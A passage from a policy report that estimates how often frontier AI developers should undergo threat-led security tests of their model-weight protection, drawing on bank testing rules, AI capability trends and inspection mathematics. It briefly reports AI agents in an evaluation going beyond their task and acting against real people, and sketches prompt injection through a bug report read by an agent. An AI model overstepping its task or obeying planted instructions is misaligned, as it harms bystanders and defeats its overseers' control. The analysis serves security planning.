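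DORA's programme works roughly this way, so a rule that required only a threat-led test every three years would demand much less of frontier developers than DORA demands of a large bank.

### Cost and capacity count for more than risk

Which firms must undergo the tests depends mainly on risk. The Commission's detailed rules cover, for example, banks that are important to the whole financial system and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt such a firm if its risk profile or its importance to financial stability does not justify a test. An individual firm's risk can also justify a different interval from the three-year default. But neither the ECB's explanation nor the recitals on testing base that default on how fast threats or systems change.

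Staffing puts a practical limit on how often firms can be tested. The Commission's earlier impact assessment implied that the EU had about 200 significant financial firms. Testing all of them every three years would mean about 67 tests a year. If each test uses four testers for 12 weeks, and a tester works 44 weeks a year, the attacks alone would occupy about 73 full-time testers. If the authorities staffed tests as the Dutch central bank does, they would need 33 to 50 people.

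| Interval | Tests a year | Full-time testers | Authority staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 67 | 73 | 33–50 |
| Two years | 100 | 109 | 50–75 |
| One year | 200 | 218 | 100–150 |

These rough figures leave out the intelligence providers and the firms' own staff. They are also based on testers moving from job to job without a break, so the real numbers would be higher.

Europe would struggle to find enough testers for more frequent tests. MFSA cites a Bank of Italy paper of May 2026, which found that the Italian market has too few skilled professionals and that the work is concentrated among a few providers. MFSA compared testing frameworks partly because compulsory tests are so new that providers may have few earlier ones to show. It concluded that experience under CBEST, iCAST, AASE or I-CRT can count as supporting evidence when a firm or authority judges a provider. Supervisors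 are therefore looking for ways to widen the pool of testers even when tests happen only every three years.

When several firms in a group share IT systems, the Commission prefers one joint test to separate tests, provided that this reduces costs and the test remains sound.

The three-year interval looks like a compromise between what supervisors would like to know and what firms, testers and authorities can manage. It may still be sensible for banks, especially alongside yearly tests, but it is weak evidence of how long a test result remains valid.

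Frontier developers face different constraints. There are so few of them that even yearly tests would add little to the total demand for testers. The first limits on testing them more often would be the time repairs take and the shortage of testers who understand AI systems.

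## How quickly a test result goes out of date at an AI developer

The result of a threat-led test can go out of date because the company has something more valuable to steal, its systems have changed, or attackers have better tools. At a frontier developer, all three happen quickly, but they affect different parts of the result.

### New models raise the stakes

The table below lists the main model versions that three developers released between December 2023 and early December 2026. Each version number counts once, however many sizes the developer offered under it. The list may omit some smaller updates, so the totals are minimums.

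| Developer | Versions | Number | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, Mythos Preview, 5, 5.2, 5.5 | 11 | 3.3 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1, 4.5, 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.2 | 13 | 2.8 months |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3, 4 | 6 | 6 months |

That makes at least 30 versions in the three years that a bank normally waits between tests. Some of these versions were large improvements on the one before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares the time horizons of two Anthropic models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ranged from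 5.3 to 66 hours.

If a developer stores a new model's weights in the same place as the old ones, behind the same approvals, a red team's route to the old weights also leads to the new ones, and the test finding still holds. The new release makes a theft more harmful, even though it doesn't by itself make one easier, so the weakness is more urgent to fix.

Counting releases is also a poor way to track how valuable the weights are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has models try to break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a range that no model had solved before. Release counts also miss internal-only models such as Anthropic's Model 2.

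A release affects an earlier test result if it changes where the weights are stored or who wants to steal them. If a developer starts serving its new model from another company's data centre, it puts a copy of the weights on machines that the last red team never attacked. A model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor may attract a foreign intelligence service that ignored the earlier model. In that case the old test's scenarios no longer match the threat, even if the servers have not changed.

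### New systems open new attack paths

The most visible change is in computing providers. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had also announced deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Each new provider brings its own administrators, login systems and physical sites. Anthropic counts this among the reasons its weights will become harder to protect.

Staff growth matters because many attacks start by targeting a person. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody left, seven in eight employees would have joined within the past three years. A test from three years ago would have measured how a much smaller group responded to a fake password-reset request.

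AI agents with access to internal systems are a newer kind of insider risk. For instance, an intruder might hide instructions in a bug report for an agent with more access than the intruder to read and follow. Testers in early 2024 would have found few such agents to exploit. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission rules for agents third among all AI security priorities by importance, and the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on fifth by cost-effectiveness.

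According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, the amount shipped per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. A nearly sixfold rise in one quarter is hard to believe unless the company changed what it counted, so the two figures may not be comparable.

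At eight times the 2024 pace, an engineer writes as much code in four and a half months as an engineer in 2024 would have written in three years. At 45 times the 2024 pace, writing that much code takes 24 days.

The figures are good evidence that a developer's software changes quickly, but weak evidence that it becomes less secure, because more lines of code don't necessarily mean more attack paths. Much of the new code may be for experiments that never touch the systems around the weights, and some of it replaces old code that had flaws of its own. Gekker and colleagues expect AI both to spread vulnerable software faster and to help audit code on a large scale.

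Defences can change quickly as well. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. A red-team report on this setup from July would have described controls that no longer existed by October. AISI is not a developer, but a developer could presumably change its defences as quickly, and an old test result could then make them look weaker than they are.

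### Attackers' tools improve within months

The most cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, the evaluator whose staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that lasted for three years, time horizons would double ten times. Models that can now do one-hour tasks would be succeeded by models that can do tasks of about 1,000 hours, which is more than half a working year.

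This is only a rough guide to how good attackers will become. Hacking overlaps with writing software, but hackers also have to avoid detection. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length, so a thousandfold longer time horizon doesn't mean a thousand times more skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

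The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even small errors in the doubling time compound. Over three years, a doubling time 10% shorter than 3.6 months gives about 11 doublings and one 10% longer gives about 9, so the results differ by a factor of four.

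Two groups have measured hacking ability more directly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It required models to succeed 80% of the time, a higher rate than METR usually requires. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

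| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, mostly software tasks | 3.6 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 7.7 | About 200 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks | 5.7 months | 6.3 | About 80 times |

The cyber figures are lower but older. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

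AISI's tasks were also self-contained puzzles, which are very different from a company's network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a more realistic test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no planted way in. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

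Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results, but someone who stole the weights could. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors therefore also shows how much more a developer can lose in a theft after one or two releases.

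Criminals may be able to get similar tools without stealing them. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model should match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November 2026, between about March and June 2027. Attackers with more money can also get further with the same model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges and found that performance kept rising as the researchers gave them more computing power.

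Expert judgements about attackers go out of date just as fast. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that scores on the company's hardest private tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60% within months. Irregular judged that AI still fell short of fully autonomous intrusions because models lost track of their plans in large, messy environments, but it warned readers not to rely on this limit. About a year later, two models broke into Zero Energy without human help.

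These trends matter most for a test in which the red team failed. Suppose four human testers spent twelve weeks in 2025 trying to reach a developer's weights and could not. The test showed that the defences could hold off four skilled people for that long, but it is poor evidence about an attacker who can pay for 100 runs of an AI model at $168 each, or $16,800 in all. Many more of those runs might fail against a real developer's network, which is larger than the Zero Energy simulation and has people watching it, but the attacker needs only one to succeed.

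The length of the testing process makes this worse. Under the EU's rules, up to 18 weeks can pass between the end of the attack and the remediation plan, not counting the authority's check. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that AI attackers can handle would become about 1.8 times as long in that period, so the developer would be planning its repairs against tools that attackers had already improved on.

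### The same weaknesses recur at banks

There is also good evidence that test results go out of date slowly. The Bank of England publishes the common findings of its CBEST tests every year, and the lists hardly change. The table compares the *2023 CBEST thematic*, the *2024 CBEST thematic* and the *2025 CBEST Thematic*.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Poor password checks, credentials in easily accessible internal stores | Weak passwords, some in plain text | Weak passwords, some in plain text or spreadsheets |
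| Access rights | Accounts with more rights than they need | Too few limits on administrators | Too few limits on administrators and service accounts |
| Monitoring | Missing or short-lived logs | Poorly tuned detection, missed data theft | Poorly tuned detection, missed data theft |
| Network separation | Poorly separated corporate networks | "Flat" networks, development mixed with production | Development mixed with production |
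| Oversharing | Technical details in job descriptions | Sensitive details in job descriptions | Sensitive details in job descriptions |

In 2023 the regulators already called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue. The 2025 edition attributes this to quick repairs that often leave the underlying cause in place. For example, a bank may change the one weak password that the red team guessed but keep the process that let an employee choose it.

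If AI developers are like banks in this respect, some of a test's findings could still hold after the systems that the red team attacked have been replaced. A developer might replace every server within two years and still give its engineers too much access to the new ones. A second test would mostly confirm what the developer already knew, and the money would be better spent on repairs.

The reports show that weak passwords are common across the sector year after year, but not that a bank that learned about its weak passwords in 2022 still had them in 2025. Each edition covers only the firms in that year's cycle and doesn't name them. The groups are small, with over 400 findings at 20 firms in the Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) and over 350 at 14 firms in its *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023). A large firm is unlikely to take part every year, so most firms in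 one edition are probably absent from the next.

The categories are also very broad. Testers could probably find an account with too many rights at almost any large company, so we learn little about whether firms are improving from seeing that weakness on every list. The regulators don't publish how many firms had each weakness, so a fall from twelve firms to four might not change the wording. There are a few signs of progress. Some banks in the 2023 cycle had well-separated networks and passwords that resisted cracking, and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) appears among the weaknesses for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

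The limited public evidence on AI developers fits the pattern at banks. The two Anthropic incidents described earlier were failures of access control and monitoring, which are on the Bank of England's list every year. Two incidents at one company can't establish a pattern, but they give no reason to think that frontier developers no longer have these problems.

### Which findings last

How long a finding stays true depends mostly on how many things must stay the same. An attack path needs every step to work, so a long path can break quickly even if each step changes only moderately fast. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each step in a five-step path has a 10% chance per month of changing in a way that blocks the intruder. The path then has a 59% chance of surviving one month and only a 4% chance of surviving six. If the chance per step is 1% a month, as it might be at a company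 that changes slowly, the path has a 74% chance of surviving six months.

A company can still be vulnerable after an attack path stops working. If the path existed because hundreds of engineers could read the weights, an intruder can get in through another engineer until the company changes how it grants access.

The table gives rough estimates for a frontier developer. Nobody has measured these lifetimes.

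| Finding | What makes it out of date | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw in an internet-facing server | A patch, or an attacker who gets there first | Hours to weeks |
| One particular attack path | A change to any of its steps | Weeks to months |
| The red team failed to reach the weights | New systems or better attack tools | Months |
| Time taken to notice the intruder | New alarms, staff or agents | Months |
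| Employees have more access than they need | A reform of how the company grants access | Years |
| The helpdesk trusts convincing callers | New procedures that staff actually follow | Years |

The first row has become more pressing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A remediation plan that arrives months after the attack is far too late for such flaws, so the control team should start those repairs during the test.

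The last two rows only partly support the argument from the CBEST reports. A finding about excessive access remains true when attackers get better tools, and the weakness becomes more dangerous because more attackers can exploit it at lower cost. A developer that decided in 2024 to tolerate a weakness because only a skilled team could use it should review that decision, even if nothing in its network has changed.

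Most of the findings that stay current are weaknesses, which can persist for years. A reassuring result usually goes out of date sooner because it depends on the whole system and on every attacker who might try it. A developer can therefore keep using an old test as a list of things to fix long after it has stopped being good evidence of security.

### Do banks change more slowly?

Banks' systems probably change more slowly than AI developers' systems, but it is hard to say by how much because there seems to be no published figure for banks that compares with Anthropic's code output. The costly upgrades that DORA prompted suggest that old technology survives in finance, and in the 2025 CBEST report the NCSC warned that organisations accumulate outdated IT as they grow. But in the same report the regulators described financial firms as increasingly reliant on cloud services, AI and interconnected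 suppliers. Changes of this kind also make an AI developer's test results go out of date.

A better comparison between developers and banks would count changes to the systems an attacker could use to reach the protected asset, such as new administrator accounts, new suppliers with access, and new places that hold a copy. Both could collect these numbers from their own records. Comparing code output would be unfair because a bank could replace its cloud provider without writing much code, and a developer could write a lot of code without changing how it stores its weights.

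Attackers' tools improve at the same speed whether the target is an AI developer or a bank. The NCSC addressed its warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), to all organisations. A bank whose defences held in 2024 has as much reason as an AI developer to doubt that they would hold against the tools of late 2026. If better attack tools justify more frequent tests for AI developers, they also justify them for banks. The case for testing AI developers more often than banks has to rest on how fast the developers' systems change and how quickly their model weights gain value.

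## How to calculate a test interval

Reliability engineers have a standard way to decide how often to check equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If a hospital's standby generator broke, nobody would know until someone tested it or the mains power went off. Testing it more often costs more money but reduces the time the hospital could be without backup power. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, sets out the mathematics. The same reasoning works for attack paths, because a company usually doesn't know about an open path until a tester or a thief finds it.

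### The formula

Suppose new attack paths to a developer's model weights open at a rate of r per year, and each path causes an expected loss of L for every year it stays open. L is the yearly chance that a thief uses the path multiplied by the damage from the theft, so a 0.1% chance of losing $5 billion gives an L of $5 million. A test costs c. For now, assume that it finds every open path and that the developer closes them all immediately.

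If the developer tests every T years, rT new paths open between one test and the next. Some open the day after a test and stay open for almost the whole interval, while others open the day before the next test. The average path is open for half the interval, or T/2. The expected loss per interval is therefore rT × T/2 × L, which comes to rLT/2 a year. The tests cost c/T a year, so:

Yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2

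A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rL/2, equals zero:

T = √(2c / (rL))

At this interval, the developer spends as much on tests each year as it expects to lose through open attack paths. Developers can use this to check any schedule. For example, a $1 million test every three years is the right amount of testing only if expected losses through those paths are about $333,000 a year.

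The square-root formula is only an approximation for the textbook's single machine, because a machine that has failed can't fail again until someone repairs it. For a developer, who can have several paths open at once, the formula is exact as long as the losses add up. They very nearly do when the chances are small. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so the losses don't add exactly, but six paths with a 0.1% chance each give a combined chance of 0.5985%, compared with 0.6% from addition.

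### Worked figures

If a test costs $1 million (slightly less than the earlier estimate for a bank-sized test of a developer) and four new paths open each year, the best interval is one year when L is $0.5 million. It falls to just under four months when L is $5 million.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. The second column converts L into a yearly chance of theft through one path, assuming a theft would cause $5 billion in damage. All the inputs are assumptions, including the four paths a year.

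| L per path | Yearly chance of theft per path | $1 million test | $4 million test | $10 million test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $56,000 | 0.001% | 3 years | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| $0.5 million | 0.01% | 1 year | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| $5 million | 0.1% | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 1 year |
| $50 million | 1% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.8 months |

For a $1 million test, the banks' three-year interval is best only if L is about $56,000. If a theft would cause a $5 billion loss, that means a chance of theft of about 1 in 90,000 per path per year. Six paths would be open on average, so the total chance would be about 1 in 15,000 a year, which is implausibly low for companies that reviewers placed at or just below SL3.

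The $5 billion figure is also a guess. If a theft cost only $50 million, the same three-year interval would fit a total chance of theft of 1 in 150 a year, which is much easier to accept. So at this test price, a three-year interval makes sense only if theft is very unlikely or would do fairly little damage.

The more expensive tests in the table represent red teams that imitate stronger attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that such attackers are harder and more expensive to simulate, and the earlier estimate for a serious imitation of a state attacker was €3.7 million. The formula gives a longer interval when the test costs more, but a stronger red team should also find paths that a smaller one would miss. At an L of $5 million, a $10 million test should happen about once a year, or about every eight and a half months if it finds twice as many paths.

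The interval should shrink as the risk grows. If L quadruples, the formula halves the interval. A developer whose weights double in value every year, with everything else constant, should shorten its interval by about 30% a year.

None of this applies to a developer's first test, which finds all the lasting paths that have built up since the company started. If four had opened each year for five years, 20 would be open, and at an L of $0.5 million they would cost $10 million a year. A $1 million test that closed them would pay for itself in about five weeks, so even someone who prefers long intervals should want the first test soon.

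### When the red team misses paths

Suppose each test finds a share d of the open paths, and that every open path has the same chance of discovery each time. A path then stays open for half an interval until the first test, plus a full interval for each test that misses it. The average number of misses is 1/d − 1, so the average time open is T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

T = √(c / (rL(1/d − 1/2)))

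When d is 100%, this is the original formula. Lower values of d shorten the interval, as the table shows for a $1 million test and four new paths a year.

| Share of paths found | Interval if L is $0.5 million | Interval if L is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| 80% | 9.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 6.9 months | 2.2 months |

Some misses are systematic rather than random. A commercial red team that has no zero-days will miss an attack path that needs one, however many times it repeats the test. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems by Rausand and Lundteigen, separates faults that a test can reveal from those that it can't, which may stay hidden until a full overhaul or a real emergency.

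In one of their examples, a yearly test can reveal 80% of faults, and an overhaul every ten years deals with the rest. By their formula, the 20% that the yearly test misses accounts for about 71% of the system's undetected downtime. Testing twice a year would reduce total undetected downtime by only 14%. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, illustrates the same problem with a system that gets partial tests and a full test after four years. By the end of the four years, most of the risk comes from the untested part.

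A developer that knows only that its testers find half of all paths can't tell whether to test more or less often, because the best interval also depends on whether they miss the same paths each time. Suppose L is $5 million. If half of all paths are invisible to the red team and it finds all the others, testing helps against only two new paths a year, and the best interval rises from 3.8 to 5.4 months. If the team instead finds a random half of all paths in each test, the best interval falls to 2.2 months.

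A developer can change testers to check whether missed attack routes could have been found. If a new red team finds routes that were open during the last test, the previous team's misses were avoidable. The ECB already recommends a new provider for every test, which should make misses more random. But if all commercial testers lack the same secret techniques, changing providers won't help, and the money would be better spent on government testers or on defences that don't depend on finding each route.

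*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version of the problem, in which tests take time and can miss faults. The extra precision would add little for a developer until someone has at least a rough estimate of d.

### Paths that close by themselves

The formula assumes that a path stays open until a test finds it. Many paths at a frontier developer probably close sooner, which weakens the case for frequent tests.

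Suppose four paths open each year and each stays open for two months on average. At any moment, an average of two-thirds of a path is open. If paths are equally likely to close at any time, a path found by a test would otherwise have stayed open for another two months on average. If L is $5 million, each test saves about $0.56 million on average, so a $1 million test costs more than it saves at any interval.

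So r should count only lasting weaknesses, such as engineers having more access than they need. A developer could estimate r from its second test. If that test takes place two years after the first and finds eight lasting weaknesses that appeared between the two tests, r is at least four a year. The developer would need records of when each weakness appeared, because the second test might also find older ones that the first red team missed.

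### Slow repairs and long tests

Companies also take time to repair what a test finds. A fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average, and Rausand and Lundteigen add the average repair time to this. If repairs take M years on average, the yearly cost becomes c/T + rL(T/2 + M). The new term, rLM, doesn't depend on T, so slow repairs can add a lot to the total cost but don't change the best interval.

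If a developer made no repairs in the 18 weeks that EU rules allow between the attack and the remediation plan, the delay would cost $6.9 million a year at an L of $5 million. That is more than the $6.3 million combined yearly cost of tests and losses at the best interval. The developer would gain more from starting repairs during the attack than from adding another test.

The length of the test also sets a minimum interval. A full test under the EU's rules takes most of a year even with quick preparation, so a developer can't complete one every four months. The table shows what a developer gives up by testing less often than the formula recommends, assuming that a test costs $1 million, four new paths appear each year and L is $5 million.

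| Interval | Tests, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.3 million | $30 million | $30.3 million |
| 2 years | $0.5 million | $20 million | $20.5 million |
| 1 year | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| 3.8 months | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $6.3 million |

Testing every year instead of every three years saves about $19 million a year. Testing every 3.8 months instead of every year would save less than $5 million more, even if it were possible. On these assumptions, a yearly test provides most of the benefit, if the developer finishes its repairs before the next one.

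### Nobody knows the chance of theft

L is the weakest input. *Optimal Maintenance Policy for a Technical System Subject to Hidden Faults* (Malinowski, 2021) offers a useful way to break it down. One of its examples is a leaking gas tank, which does no damage until there is a spark nearby. The expected damage depends on how often sparks occur and how likely each one is to cause an explosion.

The yearly chance that a developer's weights are stolen through an open attack path can be estimated by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that each one succeeds through that path. If a capable state makes a serious attempt every two years, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding this way, the yearly chance is 0.1%. Estimating the two parts separately helps because different people know them. An intelligence agency may know how often states try, and a red team can judge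 how hard a path is to find and use.

Malinowski also derives the conditions under which inspections are worth their cost. When those conditions aren't met, it is cheaper to run the system until it breaks and then replace it. That may suit a cheap machine, but a developer can't undo the theft of a model by training a new one.

Even with this breakdown, honest estimates of the yearly chance per path could range from 0.001% to 1%. Because of the square root, a thousandfold range in L becomes a 32-fold range in the interval, from three years to about five weeks. That range is too wide to treat the formula's answer as the correct interval. The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out what someone who favours a certain interval must believe about the risk.

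If L lies in a narrower range, between $0.5 million and $5 million, an interval of just under seven months costs at most 17% more than the best interval for the true value of L. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* takes a similar approach to an unknown chance of failure and derives a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

L also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $0.5 billion and everyone else $4.5 billion, for instance because criminals use the stolen model for cyberattacks. With a 0.1% chance per path, the developer's own L is $0.5 million and its best interval is one year. For society as a whole, L is $5 million and the best interval is 3.8 months. Even a developer that calculates carefully and honestly will therefore test too rarely from the public's point of view, which is a good reason for a regulator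 to set the interval.

### A check on total spending

Tests are only one part of a security budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model of how large the whole budget should be. A firm starts with a chance v that an attack would succeed, and spending z on security lowers this chance to S(z, v). If D is the damage from a breach, weighted by the chance that anyone attempts one, the firm should choose the z that maximises:

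(v − S(z, v)) × D − z

The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without new spending. In one of their examples, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000, or 25%, which halves the chance of a breach.

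The formula for the test interval is a special case of this model. If a developer already tests every T₀ years and spends an extra z a year on more frequent tests, its expected loss is divided by 1 + zT₀/c. This has the same form as the $400,000 example, for which Gordon and Loeb give a maximum spend of 25% of the expected loss. With a three-year interval and an L of $5 million, the expected loss is $30 million a year, and the best schedule adds about $2.8 million a year in test spending, or 9% of that loss.

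The interval formula automatically satisfies the 37% limit, so the limit can't reveal a mistake in the formula. It is more useful as a check on the whole security budget. Suppose a developer would face a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion theft if it spent nothing more on security. Its expected loss would be $50 million a year, and the limit would be about $18 million. A $10 million test every year would use more than half of that, leaving about $8 million for repairs and all other security spending. The developer would probably do better with a cheaper test and more repairs.

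The 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that satisfy all of the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. In these cases, a fixed sum removes almost all of the risk. If spending $9 million would eliminate a $10 million expected loss, a firm should spend it, although the 37% limit would allow only $3.7 million. Isolating the weights from outside networks might be such an expense, since half of the work might give much less than half of the protection.

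Mathematicians later proved that the 37% limit holds whenever S is log-convex, which roughly means that each extra dollar removes at most as large a share of the remaining risk as the one before. Nobody has shown that security spending at AI developers meets this condition.

The model also treats attackers as a fixed hazard that doesn't change with the defender's security. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker who weighs costs against gains and attacks more often when it is profitable. They found that the defender may then rationally spend up to the entire potential loss, because enough security can deter the attacker completely. In some cases partial security is worse than none, since attackers try hardest against targets of medium difficulty.

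In one model, an attacker gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls to about the cost of an attempt divided by the gain. Suppose a state values a model's weights at $5 billion and can mount an operation for $10 million, RAND's budget for OC4. To deter it, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success to about 0.2% per operation. If the developer stopped 99 out of 100 operations, the state would still have good reason to keep trying. Few developers could meet that standard, so it would be unwise to assume that a few good tests will stop a state from trying.

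Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model, and acknowledged that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities of a threat or a vulnerability. They also assumed a firm that cares only about average losses, and noted that a risk-averse firm would spend more. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds that the original is static and holds its main parameters constant. This does not suit model weights, which may become much more valuable within a year. The 37% limit is a reasonable guide to what a developer should spend against ordinary criminals to protect its own profits, but a poor reason to refuse a test that simulates attacks by states, where most of the damage could fall on other people.

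## Testing more often without repeating the full test

A full test takes most of a year even on a fast timetable, while a developer's systems can change within weeks. A developer that wants more recent results needs smaller tests between full ones, or continuous checks. The table compares the main options for one developer, using the rates from the worked bill, where a full test costs €1.19 million. The team sizes and the bounty budget are assumptions.

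| Schedule | What starts it | What it covers | Cost per year | Share of one full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every three years | Calendar | The whole route to the weights | €0.40 million | 33% |
| Full test every year | Calendar | The whole route | €1.19 million | 100% |
| Rolling tests, two a year | Calendar | One part of the route at a time | €0.61 million | 51% |
| Event-triggered test | A change in systems or threat | The part that changed | €0.30 million per event | 25% |
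| Standing red team of four | Runs all year | Whatever the team chooses | €1.76 million | 148% |
| Two resident inspectors | Present all year | Controls, records and repairs | €0.24 million | 20% |
| Bug bounties | An outsider's report | Mostly internet-facing systems | €0.20 million | 17% |
| Weekly AI tests | Calendar | Networks and software | €0.17 million | 14% |

### A full test every year

Testing every year instead of every three years triples the cost and leaves at most ten weeks between one remediation plan and the next test. It also sacrifices some secrecy, because if each attack lasts twelve weeks, a red team is at work about 23% of the time instead of 8%. An analyst who notices something odd then has more reason to assume it is the test, and may be slower to report a real spy.

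A simple remedy is to require defenders to respond in full to every intruder and to let only the control team call them off. The authority can also vary the starting date by several months, so that nobody expects an attack every spring. But neither measure gives developers more time for repairs, so a full test every two years, with smaller tests in between, looks better for most of them.

### One part at a time

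A developer could divide the route an intruder would take to its model weights into four parts: staff accounts and the helpdesk, suppliers and cloud providers, research systems and the AI agents that work on them, and the machines that hold the weights. Every six months a red team would test one part, starting with the access an intruder would have on reaching that part. Each test would cost about €303,000: €90,000 for three testers for four weeks, €15,000 for ten days of intelligence work, €180,000 for 90 days of the developer's staff time, and about €18,000 for the authority's time.

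Four of these tests cost about as much as one full test, and a developer that runs two a year tests each part once every two years. Rolling tests therefore don't save money, but they let engineers repair one part while the testers attack another, and the developer can return early to a part that changes quickly.

Partial tests give less realistic results than full ones. Four weeks is too short to imitate a patient intruder, and testing one part at a time can make the defences look worse than they are. Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of noticing an intruder in each of the four parts, independently of the others. They would miss the intruder in half of the partial tests, on average, yet catch 94% of intruders who had to pass through all four parts. Partial tests can also make the defences look better than they are. If a supplier's login also opens a research system, the planners of each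 test may assume that the other test covers it.

Partial tests suit purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. Gekker and colleagues expect purple-teaming to give richer findings than either team would produce alone, because the defenders can adapt at once. It can't measure how long a spy would go unnoticed, but it is cheaper. In the worked bill, the control team's 242 staff days, out of the developer's 350, cost €484,000. An open test would save only part of that, because someone would still need to hire the testers and watch for accidents.

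### Tests after a change

Larger changes and incidents already trigger DORA's ordinary tests, which also run on a regular schedule. A rule for threat-led tests would need narrower triggers, because something changes at a frontier developer every day. Anthropic has released a new version about every 14 weeks. If each release started a full test, a twelve-week attack would end only about two weeks before the next began.

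More useful triggers are events that put a copy of the weights somewhere new, let new people reach it, or attract a stronger attacker.

| Event | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A new data centre or cloud provider receives the weights | Partial test of that site and the login systems it shares with others |
| The developer changes how it stores the weights or approves access | Partial test that starts from an engineer's account |
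| An intruder gets in | Retrace the route after repairs, then look for similar ones |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Bring the next full test forward and use a stronger red team |

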